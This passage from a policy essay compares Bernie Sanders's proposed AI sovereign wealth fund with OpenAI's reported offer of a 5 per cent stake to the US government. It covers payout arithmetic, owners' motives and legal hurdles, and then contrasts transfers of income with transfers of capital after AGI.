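| Public stake | Value of *k* | Left immediately | Growth needed to recover $100 | Left after tenfold growth |
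|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | $95 | 5.3% | $950 |
| 50% | 0.5 | $50 | 100% | $500 |

Unlike the rule for countries, both proposals would also divide existing wealth, so they break the no-loss floor until the company grows enough to make up for the transfer. Sanders could satisfy the floor by having the public take half of any increase above today's value. This would raise less money, and none if prices fell.

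The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give each American more than $1,000 a year. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), and at the same payout rate it would give each American about $6 a year. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave a 5 per cent stake, the annual payment would be about $100 each.

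It is also unclear where Sanders's fund would get the cash for its payments. Leading AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. His office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses instead of the government. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would lose as much as all other shareholders combined.

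The $200 million threshold would also mean that a company with $199 million in sales owed nothing, while one that passed the threshold had to give up half its equity. Some companies would probably stop growing, split up or delay sales. A stake that rose gradually with size would avoid this problem.

#### Why owners might offer 5 per cent

OpenAI's owners may have reasons other than generosity. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models.

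The insurance could be worth buying even if the only danger were a bill like Sanders's. Giving away 5 per cent costs a shareholder as much, on average, as a 10 per cent chance of losing half. Owners who thought the risk was higher, and that the gift would remove it, would profit from giving. The offer may therefore show how much the owners would pay to avoid a larger demand, but little about how much the public should receive.

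Neither proposal was close to taking effect in October 2026. Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026), and was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service report warning that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer on constitutional grounds. Altman's plan would probably need approval from Congress too, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

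Both funds would pay only Americans. A Norwegian pension fund with shares in an American AI company would lose half of those shares under Sanders's bill and receive nothing back. The bill would spread the gains more equally within the United States, but it would also move some of them there from abroad.

### Transfers of income and transfers of capital

Two arrangements can give people the same amount of money this year and leave them with very different security. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify proposals by how much control they give people over capital, the assets that would produce most income after AGI:

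| Arrangement | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Its present owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Its present owners, subject to tax and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Payments or services | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and the dividends | Each citizen |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can shut down | Each citizen, directly |

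The first two arrangements transfer income, and the last two transfer capital. A sovereign wealth fund lies in between, because citizens own the capital only through the state. Yelizarova notes that Alaska can cut or pause the yearly dividend from its oil fund, since residents have no formal ownership of the fund. The payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. By contrast, tribal law protects the payments that the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians makes from casino revenue.

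Sanders's fund would leave citizens in a position closer to that of Alaskans. Its commission would vote the shares and appoint company directors. But Congress would still have to approve the spending, so a future Congress could keep the shares and stop the payments. OpenAI's proposal might go further towards universal basic capital, since Axios mentions putting shares into Trump accounts, which are government-backed investment accounts for children.

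The case for transferring capital is that people will need another source of political influence if, as Laine fears, nobody needs their work. If owners then stopped paying a basic income, citizens could still vote their shares or, if they had kill switches, turn machines off. Trammell and Ho reply that such fears may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value. This is some evidence that such transfers can last, but those countries still depend on other people's work, so it doesn't show that transfers would last in an economy that depended on nobody's work.

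People could also use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital anyway: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, and a large fund can make investments that small savers cannot. But capital gives people no lasting guarantee if they can sell it, as the sale of Russian privatisation vouchers showed. A ban on selling, like the one proposed for shares in space, would protect the income but stop people from using the wealth in an emergency.

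The distinction also applies to the population part of a blended rule. If A pays C a yearly sum, A can stop whenever the agreement becomes inconvenient. If C owns shares in A's companies, A would have to confiscate them, which would be harder to disguise and might frighten other investors. Data centres on C's territory would be safer still. Yelizarova argues that public bodies would have to secure equity before private owners had locked in their positions, when it was not yet known which companies would earn the most. A poor country that waited for better information would probably have to pay much more.
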